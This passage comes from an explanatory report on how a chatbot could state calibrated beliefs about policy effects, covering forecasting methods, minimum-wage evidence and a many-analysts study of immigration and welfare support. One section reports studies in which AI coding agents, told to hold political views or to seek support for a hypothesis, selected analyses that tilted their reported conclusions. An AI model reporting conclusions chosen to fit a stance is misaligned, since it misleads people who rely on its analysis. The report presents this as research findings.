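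The causal effect of a policy is known in a simulator, but not in a real policy dispute. A good score shows that a model can work out effects in a world with fixed rules, but not whether it can do so in an economy, where nobody knows all the rules. Lee and colleagues did find one error in both simulated and real settings: models set the upper end of their ranges too low in long-range Freeciv forecasts and in forecasts of historical US measles cases, as the human panel did for COVID-19 deaths in 2021.

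### Truth serum, proxies and later panels

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another substitute for resolution, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 epidemiologists say whether a mask mandate would have saved at least 10,000 lives. 40% say yes, but their typical prediction was that 25% would. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

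$$\text{yes: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.25} = 0.47 \qquad \text{no: } \ln\frac{0.60}{0.75} = -0.22$$

The minority answer scores higher, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. In theory, this scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes "yes" will expect more people to answer "yes" than the average person predicts, and so should expect "yes" to score well.

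This reasoning requires everyone to have the same prior beliefs, and Lehmann notes that real respondents often don't. In a political dispute, "yes" might be more common than predicted only because the "no" camp rarely talks to anyone who disagrees. The method also collects categorical answers, so at best it shows that 40% of the experts sincerely believe the claim, which is different from a 40% probability that the claim is true.

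Most experiments on the truth serum haven't really tested the formula, because the researchers simply told people that honesty would maximize their reward. That assurance alone can make answers more honest. In one experiment, people who were asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings, or 47% if they had received the assurance, while people whose donations were real gave 44%. A related scheme did worse when players could see how it paid. They soon coordinated on false answers and were less truthful than people on flat pay.

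A short-run proxy is an earlier event that should change the forecast of interest. For a mask mandate, it could be hospital admissions a month later. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts to find such proxies for the risk of human extinction from AI. Their questions due to resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. Even the best of all their questions provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the final answer would. Forecasting hospital admissions well would demonstrate skill at forecasting admissions, but it wouldn't establish how much of any fall the mandate caused.

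Forecasters could also bet on what a later panel will conclude. Astral Codex Ten describes a chain of markets in which traders predict the next market's price five years later, until traders in the last market predict the real outcome. A policy's effect can't be observed directly, so such a chain could not end in a real outcome. A panel in 2030 would have more studies than forecasters had in 2020, but it would still be estimating what would have happened without the policy. A good record on such bets shows that a forecaster can predict expert opinion, including any bias the experts still have.

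Consistency checks don't require outcomes or panels. A forecaster who gives 60% to "the mandate saves at least 10,000 lives" and 65% to "it saves at least 20,000" has made a mistake, since the second claim can't be true without the first. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found substantial inconsistencies of this general kind in language models. But passing a consistency check is only weak evidence that the probabilities are accurate, because a forecaster can reason consistently from a false theory of epidemics.

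### Predicting trials before the results are out

Randomized trials come closest to resolving a causal question. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so a severe winter that raises deaths should affect both groups about equally instead of making a mandate look deadly. If forecasters record their estimates before the results come out, researchers can score them like any other forecast.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well language models predict the results of economics studies. Economists often register a trial's design publicly before they have results. Vivalt gave these plans to models without web access and asked for the expected effect and a range. She compared the answers with results first published after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them on randomized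 trials.

GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Vivalt tested, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is about 5 points. A benchmark that predicted the average effect from the other papers had a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was 39% lower than the benchmark's, and 55% lower on the questions where Vivalt could remove the noise in the trials.

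An 80% range should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models did so 75% to 83% of the time. The models' errors were generally larger where their ranges were wider. This is direct evidence that language models can state a reasonable effect-size distribution, which participants in the COVID-19 tournament were never asked to give.

Vivalt acknowledges that well-documented trials may be the easiest to predict, and she could score only results that matched the registered questions closely enough. She also can't fully rule out that some results leaked into the models' training data, but the models still beat the benchmark after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those they had predicted best.

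Most of these trials also differ from the policies that people argue about. One question was how a pricing change would affect the chance that a shop visitor bought something. Nobody can randomly assign a nationwide mask mandate within a country, because it covers everyone, and a nationwide policy can change prices, laws and habits in ways that a trial on a few thousand people won't capture. If a model has a good record on trials, its credences about causal effects deserve some trust, especially for policies that resemble the trials.

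Governments could encourage honest forecasts about many policies without testing all of them. As Lehmann explains, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. A government could collect forecasts on 100 local policies, run trials of five chosen at random, and pay forecasters for accuracy on those five. Because forecasters wouldn't know in advance which five would be tested, they would do best to be honest about all 100.

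Researchers could also use these data to test a model for political lean. They could sort the trials by which camp would welcome a large effect, then check whether the model's errors tend to favor one side. Vivalt doesn't report such a test.

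## Minimum wages: expert panels and ranges of effect

A chatbot asked whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment can draw on surveys, which show what share of economists expect job losses, and on research reviews, which estimate how large the losses are. The survey percentages are easier to quote, but they are a poor basis for a credence.

### A panel of economists

In September 2011 the University of Chicago's business school began asking prominent economists whether they agreed with statements about policy. The Clark Center for Global Markets now runs the panel, which journalists knew for years as the IGM Forum. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, say that the panel represents seven leading departments equally and that its members differ in age, sex and political persuasion. Kozlowski and Van Gunten (2023), in *Are economists overconfident?*, count 51 members up to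 2018, from Harvard, MIT, Berkeley, Chicago, Yale, Stanford and Princeton.

Members can strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree, say they are uncertain, or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The center publishes both the unweighted percentages and a set weighted by confidence, in which an economist who reports 8 counts twice as much as one who reports 4.

Weighting can reverse a result. Suppose four of ten economists agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 9, and six disagree, each with a confidence of 4. The plain share who agree is 40%, but the weighted share is

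$$\frac{4\times 9}{4\times 9+6\times 4}=\frac{36}{60}=60\%$$

In practice it has done much less. The Clark Center asked its panel whether a federal minimum wage of $9 an hour "would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment". The table below shows the results, and its middle column leaves out the four of 38 members who gave no view.

| Answer on $9 | All members | Members with a view | Weighted by confidence |
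|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| Uncertain | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Disagree | 32% | 35% | 38% |

Most of the apparent rise in agreement, from 34% to 40%, comes from dropping the people who gave no view. The weighting added about two points to each side, because the uncertain members reported less confidence.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident economists are right more often. Reassuringly, Kozlowski and Van Gunten found across more than 200 of the panel's questions that members were about 0.9 points more confident within their own specialty and less confident when the panel disagreed. But on the most ideological questions, which include the minimum wage, the most ideological fifth of members reported 1.2 points more confidence than the least ideological fifth. This was true of both supporters and opponents of government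 intervention. Gordon and Dahl found that economists with doctorates from Chicago were about 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, other things equal.

Neither paper tests accuracy, and nobody could test it for most of the panel's statements, because the questions never resolve. The closest evidence comes from forecasts of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts, as well as students and online workers, to forecast how hard people would work at a simple online task under 15 different incentives. Each forecaster also estimated how many of their own forecasts would be close to the result. This confidence measure predicted accuracy among PhD students, MBA students and online workers, but DellaVigna and Pope don't report the same for the academic experts, who most resemble the Chicago panel.

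A forecaster's accuracy on one test question was a better predictor of their accuracy on the others. For every 100 points closer a non-expert came on that question, their other forecasts were about 30 points closer on average, compared with 9 points for experts. Academic rank and citations didn't predict accuracy, and the average of everyone's forecasts beat 96% of the individual experts.

Professional economic forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Gaskell describes a Berkeley study of a long-running survey of them, in which they were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. Weighting answers by confidence could still help, since the more confident forecasters may have been more accurate than the others. But there is little reason to trust the Chicago panel's weighted figures over its unweighted ones. The center could make a better case for weighting by asking members a few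 questions whose answers will become known, then weighting their responses by their scores.

### A share of experts is not a probability

A better weighting scheme would still produce a share of experts, which can change much more than the probabilities those experts assign. Suppose 40 economists have read the same studies, and each thinks there is a 60% chance that a wage increase reduces employment. If they agree with any statement they consider more likely than not, all 40 will agree. If a new study then lowers each economist's estimate to 45%, none will agree, so a drop of 15 percentage points in their estimates takes the share who agree from 100% to zero.

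The panel's minimum-wage results also depend heavily on the adverbs in the question. In 2015 the Clark Center asked whether gradually raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2020 would leave low-wage employment "substantially lower". 26% agreed and 24% disagreed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, and 38% were uncertain, according to Equitable Growth's *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*. A smaller share expected harm from $15 than from $9, although hardly any economist thinks the larger increase is safer for jobs.

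The members' comments help explain this. Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." William Nordhaus of Yale expected employment to be lower by perhaps 1% to 2%, which is more useful than any of the available options. Members were later asked only whether a $15 minimum would lower employment for low-wage workers "in many states", and the Cato Institute reports that 50% agreed. Since September 2022 the Clark Center has used only two words for the size of an effect. Its *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" as large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", and "measurable" as having a clear direction. The definitions should make answers more consistent, but members still have to decide for themselves how many lost jobs matter.

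Other surveys found much higher shares. The John Locke Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank, cites one in which 84% of economists expected a $15 minimum to reduce youth employment and 56% expected it to reduce adult employment. In a late-1940s poll, 90% agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. Some of the gap between 90% and 26% reflects a change of opinion, which Equitable Growth credits largely to research by David Card and Alan Krueger, but the older question covered only the direction of the effect. Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reports a newer survey in which nearly three-quarters of economists opposed a $15 minimum. Opposition is even harder to convert into a probability of job losses, because it also depends on how much someone values higher pay for workers who keep their jobs.

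### The Congressional Budget Office's range

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, estimates how many jobs a given increase in the minimum wage would eliminate. Its July 2019 report, *The Effects on Employment and Family Income*, covers three possible federal minimums for 2025. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour when the report was published.

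| Minimum wage by 2025 | Median estimate of jobs lost | Range with a two-thirds chance | Workers below the new minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | about 0 | about 0 to 0.1 million | 1.5 million |
| $12 | 0.3 million | about 0 to 0.8 million | 5 million |
| $15 | 1.3 million | about 0 to 3.7 million | 17 million |

On these figures, whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and by how much, depends on how far the new minimum exceeds what people would earn anyway. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how fast wages will grow without the law, and because economists disagree about how strongly employers respond to higher pay.

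Economists express that response as an own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in affected workers' employment for each 1% rise in their pay. An elasticity of −0.25 means that raising their pay by 10% would cut their employment by 2.5%. In a later note on its methods, the Congressional Budget Office gave a full probability distribution for the elasticity in the first year after a typical increase. It assigned a one-third chance to values between about zero and −0.25 and another third to values between −0.25 and −0.75. It split the remaining third roughly equally between positive values, which mean employment rises, and values below −0.75.

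This effect-size distribution implies about an 83% chance that employment falls.

For the $15 proposal, CBO changed the median from −0.25 to −0.38, mainly because studies that compared shorter- and longer-run effects found that losses tend to grow over several years. Several Chicago panelists raised a deeper problem that this adjustment can't remove, which is that most of the evidence comes from modest increases. Eric Maskin of Harvard wasn't sure that it was very informative about one so large.

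### How the estimate changed

*$15 minimum wage would cost 1.4 million jobs* (Mashayekhi, 2021) reports CBO's February 2021 estimate that raising the minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. The job-loss figure was a mean, whereas CBO's 2019 estimate was a median. The mean is higher than the median because, in CBO's distribution, losses are unlikely to be much smaller than the median but have a small chance of being far larger. CBO prefers the mean because it matters most for projecting effects on the budget.

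A researcher writing in Common Dreams (2021) objected that the change gave more weight to the papers with the largest job losses. The new estimate of 1.4 million lost jobs implied an elasticity of −0.48, while the researcher's own reading of the evidence put losses under 500,000. Changing only the elasticity, to −0.17, would lower the new estimate to about 0.5 million, which is enough to explain a gap that size.

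The critic also complained that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted the first University of Washington study of Seattle's minimum wage, which found large losses, but not a more positive follow-up. CBO replied that the follow-up tracked only people who already had jobs. It would have missed employers who stopped hiring, so CBO couldn't derive a comparable elasticity from it. That is a good reason to leave the follow-up out, but the first study's elasticity of −1.7 was the most extreme on the list.

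The eleven studies on the list fell into two clusters. Five had elasticities between −0.9 and −1.7, and the other six were at −0.25 or milder, including one at +0.4. Replacing one mild study with a severe one would have moved the list's median from −0.25 or milder to about −0.9. CBO estimated its distribution by repeatedly sampling from these and other studies, and it put one-third of the probability between −0.25 and −0.75, where none of the eleven lay. A range like this depends on judgments about which studies to include, much as a Bayesian estimate of COVID-19's origin depends on which facts count as data.

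By December 2023 the estimated loss had halved, even though the proposed wage was higher. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) gives a mean loss of 0.7 million jobs for a minimum of $17 by 2029. The CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* attributes the drop mainly to the later date and faster expected wage growth, because more workers would already earn close to $17 by then. A new method for calculating elasticities mattered less. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that economists changed their minds about employers.

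### Two reviews and a unit of measurement

Arindrajit Dube and David Neumark are prominent on opposite sides of the academic dispute. In *Impacts of minimum wages*, a 2019 review for the British government, Dube reported a median own-wage elasticity of −0.17. In a 2021 review, Neumark and Peter Shirley reported a median of −0.13 and a mean of −0.27 from eight estimates.

The Congressional Budget Office points out that Neumark and Shirley's median, which looks milder than Dube's, is in different units. A 10% rise in the legal minimum usually raises affected workers' average pay by less than 10%, because some of them already earn more than the old minimum. In past increases, the legal minimum rose 1.66 times as much as pay did, so CBO multiplies Neumark and Shirley's figures by 1.66.

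| Source | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dube | −0.17 | – |
| Neumark and Shirley, converted | −0.22 | −0.45 |
| CBO, first year | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The medians are surprisingly close. Dube's implies that a 10% rise in low-wage workers' pay would eliminate 1.7% of their jobs, and Neumark and Shirley's implies 2.2%. Neumark and Shirley's mean is twice their median because a few studies found very large losses. Much of the argument is therefore about how much weight to give those studies.

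Publication bias is one reason to discount large estimates of job losses. It occurs when journals prefer striking or statistically significant results, so published studies are not a fair sample of all the studies conducted. Suppose the true elasticity of employment with respect to the minimum wage is −0.1 and a small study has a standard error of 0.2. An estimate is conventionally significant only if it is about two standard errors or more from zero, so this study would find a significant loss only if its estimate were −0.4 or lower. If journals publish only significant results, every published study with this standard error that finds a loss will overstate it at least fourfold.

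Researchers look for publication bias by comparing estimates of different precision. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect, with small ones scattered evenly on both sides. If the small studies mostly show big job losses, others that found little effect probably went unpublished. In 2009, Hristos Doucouliagos and T. D. Stanley applied this approach to 1,492 estimates from 64 studies. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for higher minimum wages, highlights their conclusion that the effect on employment was small or absent.

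CBO knew about publication bias and consulted six analyses that corrected for it. The bias can also favor findings that a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, if editors find those more interesting. Correcting for missing studies won't fix a flaw that the precise studies share, such as a poor choice of comparison states.

### One belief, two headlines

Suppose an economist's belief about the elasticity is a normal distribution with a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Zero is 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that employment falls is 77%. An elasticity of −0.4 is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a larger fall is 11%. Two newspapers could both describe this belief accurately, one reporting that a higher minimum wage will probably reduce employment and the other that it is very unlikely to reduce it by much.

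Two people can also give nearly the same answer to the yes-or-no question and still disagree about what matters. The table compares this economist's belief with CBO's distribution.

| Chance that the elasticity is | Invented economist | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 (any loss) | 77% | about 83% |
| below −0.25 | 31% | 50% |
| below −0.75 | 0.1% | about 17% |

Their probabilities that employment will fall differ by six points, but CBO considers a very large loss more than 100 times as likely. A chatbot that gave only the first row would leave out the main disagreement.

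Some headlines have reported only one end of CBO's range for job losses. Carroll's *Raising minimum wage to $15 would cost up to 3.7 million jobs* leads with the top of the 2019 range, although the median was 1.3 million. A headline based on the bottom of the range could have reported no job losses. "Up to" is also misleading because the range left a one-third chance of an outcome outside it, including losses above 3.7 million. After the 2021 estimate, Restaurant Business reported that both sides thought the figures proved them right.

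Advocates often omit the range. A current proposal would raise the federal minimum wage to $25 and give some businesses until 2039 to comply. The Daily Signal's *Democrats’ Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable* cites an estimate from the Employment Policies Institute that the proposal would eliminate 5.01 million jobs. Giving the figure to the nearest 10,000 is false precision, since CBO's two-thirds range for a much smaller increase was 3.7 million jobs wide. The institute also argues that most research over three decades finds that minimum wages reduce employment, but this counts studies by direction and ignores the size of the effects.

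A chatbot could summarize the middle and both ends of CBO's distribution in two sentences. If a higher minimum wage raised low-wage workers' pay by 10%, their employment would probably fall by around 2.5% within a year. There is about a one-in-six chance that it would not fall, and a similar chance that it would fall by more than 7.5%.

### California's $20 fast-food wage

California provided a newer test in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour while its general minimum stayed at $16. In 2025, Jeffrey Clemens, whose *Making Sense of the Minimum Wage* (2019) had challenged the view that large increases do little harm, and two colleagues estimated that fast-food employment had fallen by a few percent relative to the rest of the country. Michael Reich and colleagues at Berkeley found no loss of jobs.

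Neither result should surprise someone who held CBO's distribution beforehand, though politicians can cite either as a refutation of the other side. The legal minimum rose by 25%. If pay followed the historical ratio of 1.66, it rose by about 15%. An elasticity of −0.25 would then mean 3.8% fewer jobs, and an elasticity of zero would mean no loss. Both values lie within the range that CBO had given a two-thirds chance.

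The two teams are trying to measure a difference of a few jobs in every hundred by comparing actual employment with what it would have been without the law, which nobody can observe. Either result should therefore shift a careful estimate of the elasticity a little, less than a headline about thousands of lost jobs, or none, would suggest.

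## Immigration and the politics of researchers

Readers might suspect that politics explains why the two teams that studied California's fast-food wage disagreed, but two teams are too few to test this. A better test would ask researchers for their views on the issue, then give many teams of them the same data and question. Nate Breznau and two colleagues began recruiting for such a study in 2018.

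### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. The idea is influential, partly because some economists use it to explain why European welfare states differ from the American one. The teams received data from an international survey that covered 31 mostly rich countries between 1985 and 2016 and asked people whether the government should be responsible for six things, such as health care and pensions. They also received figures on immigrants' share of each population (the stock) and on changes in it (the flow).

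Every team first reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect, then designed its own test and submitted the plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. A quarter were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and significant, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

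Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the spread with 107 features of the models and teams. The design choices they identified explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' characteristics, including their expertise and their views on immigration, explained at most 1.2%. Breznau and colleagues attribute the unexplained variation, about 95%, to hundreds of decisions so small that researchers barely notice making them. Teams in less political fields also make different choices when they analyze the same data. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes 70 teams that analyzed one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

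The disagreement looks much smaller when judged by the size of the effects. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero. With tens of thousands of survey respondents, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) conceded in *Reply to Mathur et al* that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. A chatbot that reported only the 54, 23 and 12 would make the teams sound far more divided than they were.

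Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, adds that the teams were in effect testing several hypotheses, since immigration might affect support for pensions and for unemployment benefits differently. Much of the variation was among estimates from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, report that 11.2% of it was between teams, which they consider enough to matter. Engzell also doubts that such data can settle a causal question. If he is right, all the teams could share an error, and a probability stated for the true effect should reflect more uncertainty than the narrow spread of their estimates suggests.

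### Sorting the teams by their views

Before the analysis, each participant rated whether their country should toughen or relax its immigration laws, on a scale from 0 (toughen most) to 6 (relax most). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses these answers to sort the teams. It calls a team pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and anti-immigration if any member chose 1 or 2. It expresses each estimate as the change in the share of people who support welfare programs when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

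| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Significant and negative | Significant and positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | – |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | 11.9% | 3.7% |

The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points of public support. Adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines widens it to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. Nearly all of the increase comes from the adjustment for discipline. This can happen if, for example, sociologists tend to favor immigration but also tend to use methods that produce lower estimates. Comparing sociologists only with other sociologists would then show a larger gap than the raw averages do.

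Borjas and Breznau trace most of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one index
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination. They found that pro-immigration teams chose combinations whose averages were 0.058 higher than those of the combinations that anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. With another measure of a team's views, the share is 54%. Both shares are probably too high, because the average for a combination that only one team used is just that team's own result.

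The original study missed the link because it compared teams while holding their modeling choices constant. If researchers' views affect their results through those choices, holding the choices constant removes the effect in question. A study of whether smoking shortens lives would have the same problem if it compared only people with equally healthy lungs.

### A dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams into detailed categories by discipline, and four teams were each the only one in their category. Because adjusting for discipline compares teams only within a category, the analysis effectively dropped these teams' 80 estimates, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. With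 the teams restored, the link between researchers' ideology and their findings is no longer statistically significant.

They also object that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, they say such patterns are rare and often signal a badly specified model, and that the original paper doesn't explain why discipline would hide a link.

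In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They found a link in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient threshold for significance (*p* < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of 84 models, and the three exceptions were the original model and two close variants. The two pairs reached opposite conclusions from the same data, much as the teams they were studying did. Counting models can't settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to count. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) observe in *Reply to Auspurg*, part of a separate exchange, that researchers disagree about which models are justified.

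A result that depends on how someone classifies four teams is weak evidence, especially with only nine anti-immigration teams, though "error" may be too strong a word for a choice of categories. Borjas and Breznau call their own analysis exploratory. It also isn't clear which answer an immigration supporter would want. A reader of the blog post remarks that some libertarians favor immigration because it might reduce support for welfare.

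The study's own article for general readers, in City Journal, nevertheless said that the results lent "some credence to conservatives' complaints of bias". The economics blogger Noah Smith, a longtime critic of Borjas, wrote in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas* (2026) that the error invalidated the whole result.

### Assigning political views to AI agents

Experimenters can randomly assign political views to AI agents, which they can't do with human researchers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the same immigration data to agents whose instructions described them as either for or against immigration. They told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent ran 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

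The two groups' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the 0.028 gap that Miao and colleagues calculate for the human teams. The two groups almost agreed in the first round but moved apart as they saw more results. When a simple model showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. A smaller gap of 0.008 remained after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real link with people's attitudes.

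Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result with newer models. Telling the agents that they held anti-immigration views changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. Explicitly telling them to look for support for the hypothesis, however, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. The two studies' results may differ partly because Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates.

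Agents can disagree even without such instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether a hypothesis was supported. A chatbot that analyzed a dataset once and gave the result as its credence would not account for this variation. Miao and colleagues' analyses cost about $1.68 each, so a chatbot could run a hundred for about $168 and report the spread.

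### How far the social sciences lean

American social scientists are mostly on the left. *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys in which 58% to 66% of US social science professors called themselves liberal and 5% to 8% conservative. In psychology the figures were 84% and 8%. Among Americans as a whole, conservatives outnumbered liberals by about two to one. These surveys are well over a decade old. The lean also varies by field, and business and engineering professors were about evenly split.

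Duarte and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock, argue that researchers in a politically one-sided field can build their values into their measures. One study of the "denial of environmental realities" counted people as deniers partly for agreeing that natural resources are plentiful as long as humans work out how to use them, though someone can believe that without denying any fact. Duarte and colleagues also worry that researchers avoid unwelcome topics and that nobody is left to question welcome conclusions. They say such a field may fail to converge on the truth, but they don't claim that most of its studies are wrong, even on politically charged subjects.

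Jussim (2023) guesses that organized skepticism starts to fail when one side outnumbers the other by about three to one, but says there is no empirical answer. The immigration experiment was lopsided by that standard, with about six participants who wanted much looser laws for each one who wanted tougher laws.

A political lean among researchers is a reason to discount the findings they would welcome, but not the ones they would dislike. Suppose neutral researchers have a 90% chance of reporting that a policy works if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. For researchers who favor the policy, the chances are 95% and 50%. By Bayes' theorem, someone who starts out 50% confident that the policy works should move to 90% after a favorable report from the neutral researchers, but only to 66% after one from the researchers who favor it. An unfavorable report from either group should lower that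 confidence to about 10%.

The result depends mostly on the invented 50%. Surveys of professors' politics can't provide a real figure, which would require measuring how often the findings a field welcomes turn out to be wrong.

### Do slanted findings fail more often?

*Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* comes closest to such a measurement. It covers 194 psychology articles whose studies other researchers had later repeated. Readers from across the political spectrum judged from each abstract whether the finding suited liberals or conservatives. Liberal findings were no less likely to replicate than conservative ones. The paper found modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less often. According to a British Psychological Society digest, the preprint put the reduction at 34% based on one group of readers' judgments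 and 6% based on the other's. These figures differ too much to base a correction on.

The study is evidence against automatically marking down every left-leaning result. But repeating a study tests only whether the same method gives the same result again, so the "denial" questionnaire could replicate perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The study also doesn't test for bias in which questions psychologists ask. Its results may not carry over to research on the effects of policies, where researchers have more choices to make and can rarely rerun events.

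In Scientific American's *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, two of the authors, Diego Reinero and Jay Van Bavel, give much of the credit to peer review. Miao and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this. They showed 40 of the agents' analyses to reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields, and for 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error. A reviewer who sees only one defensible analysis can't tell whether its author chose it from many.

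### Two averages of the same results

Suppose 80% of the teams studying a policy lean left and report an effect of +0.1, while 20% lean right and report −0.1. The average across teams is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. Giving each camp equal weight makes the average zero. The true effect could be 0.06, zero or something else, depending on how wrong each camp is.

| If the true effect is | Left-leaning teams' error | Right-leaning teams' error |
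|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.06 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| −0.10 | +0.20 | 0 |
| −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

The plain average is correct only if the right-leaning teams' error is four times as large as the left-leaning teams'. Equal weighting is correct only if the two errors are the same size and in opposite directions, which may not be true because one camp could have better methods. In the last row, both camps overestimate the effect, perhaps because they share a flawed dataset, so any weighted average of their results overestimates it too. The teams' reported results fit every row equally well.

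### Ways to allow for a lean

Reweighting is the easiest remedy, but it requires choosing weights. Matching the American public, with two conservatives for every liberal, would turn the 0.06 into −0.03, although the public's politics aren't evidence about the policy. The choice hardly matters in the immigration experiment. Weighting the three groups in Borjas and Breznau's table by their number of teams gives an average of almost exactly zero, and giving the pro- and anti-immigration teams equal weight gives −0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point of public support.

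A wider range makes fewer assumptions, since it doesn't require knowing which camp is wrong. If each of *n* teams has its own random error with standard deviation σ, and all share an error with standard deviation τ, then the error in their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\tau^2}$$

If each team's independent error has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1 and the teams share no error, averaging 100 teams reduces the uncertainty to 0.01. If they also share an error with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.05, the uncertainty falls only to 0.051, and adding more teams would barely help. A chatbot summarizing a one-sided field should therefore not become much more confident just because the fortieth study agrees with the first thirty-nine. This remedy is limited because τ is a guess, and a range wide enough to cover every possible bias would be useless to readers.

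Judging methods without seeing the results gives a reason to trust some teams more than others. Breznau and colleagues had participants rank other teams' models from rough descriptions before they saw those teams' results. Moderate teams' models scored highest, averaging 0.35 on a standardized scale, followed by those of anti-immigration teams at 0.03 and pro-immigration teams at −0.33. When Borjas and Breznau weighted the estimates by these scores, the link with ideology remained. They also acknowledge that the participants may have preferred conventional methods, which aren't necessarily the most accurate.

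Miao and colleagues propose a check on selective reporting called the "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They use AI agents to estimate it. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses gave results in the most extreme 5% of the range predicted from the agents' analyses. That figure depends on how well the agents' analyses represent the plausible ones.

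Opponents can also agree on a test before either side knows the answer. The replication study's team, which included rivals with different expectations, registered its analysis plan before working with the data. This approach is slow, and both sides can still share a mistake, but neither can easily dismiss the result afterwards. Borjas, Breznau, Auspurg and Brüderl could do the same by agreeing on how to classify disciplines and then rerunning the experiment with more researchers who want stricter immigration laws.

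## US crime trends since 2020

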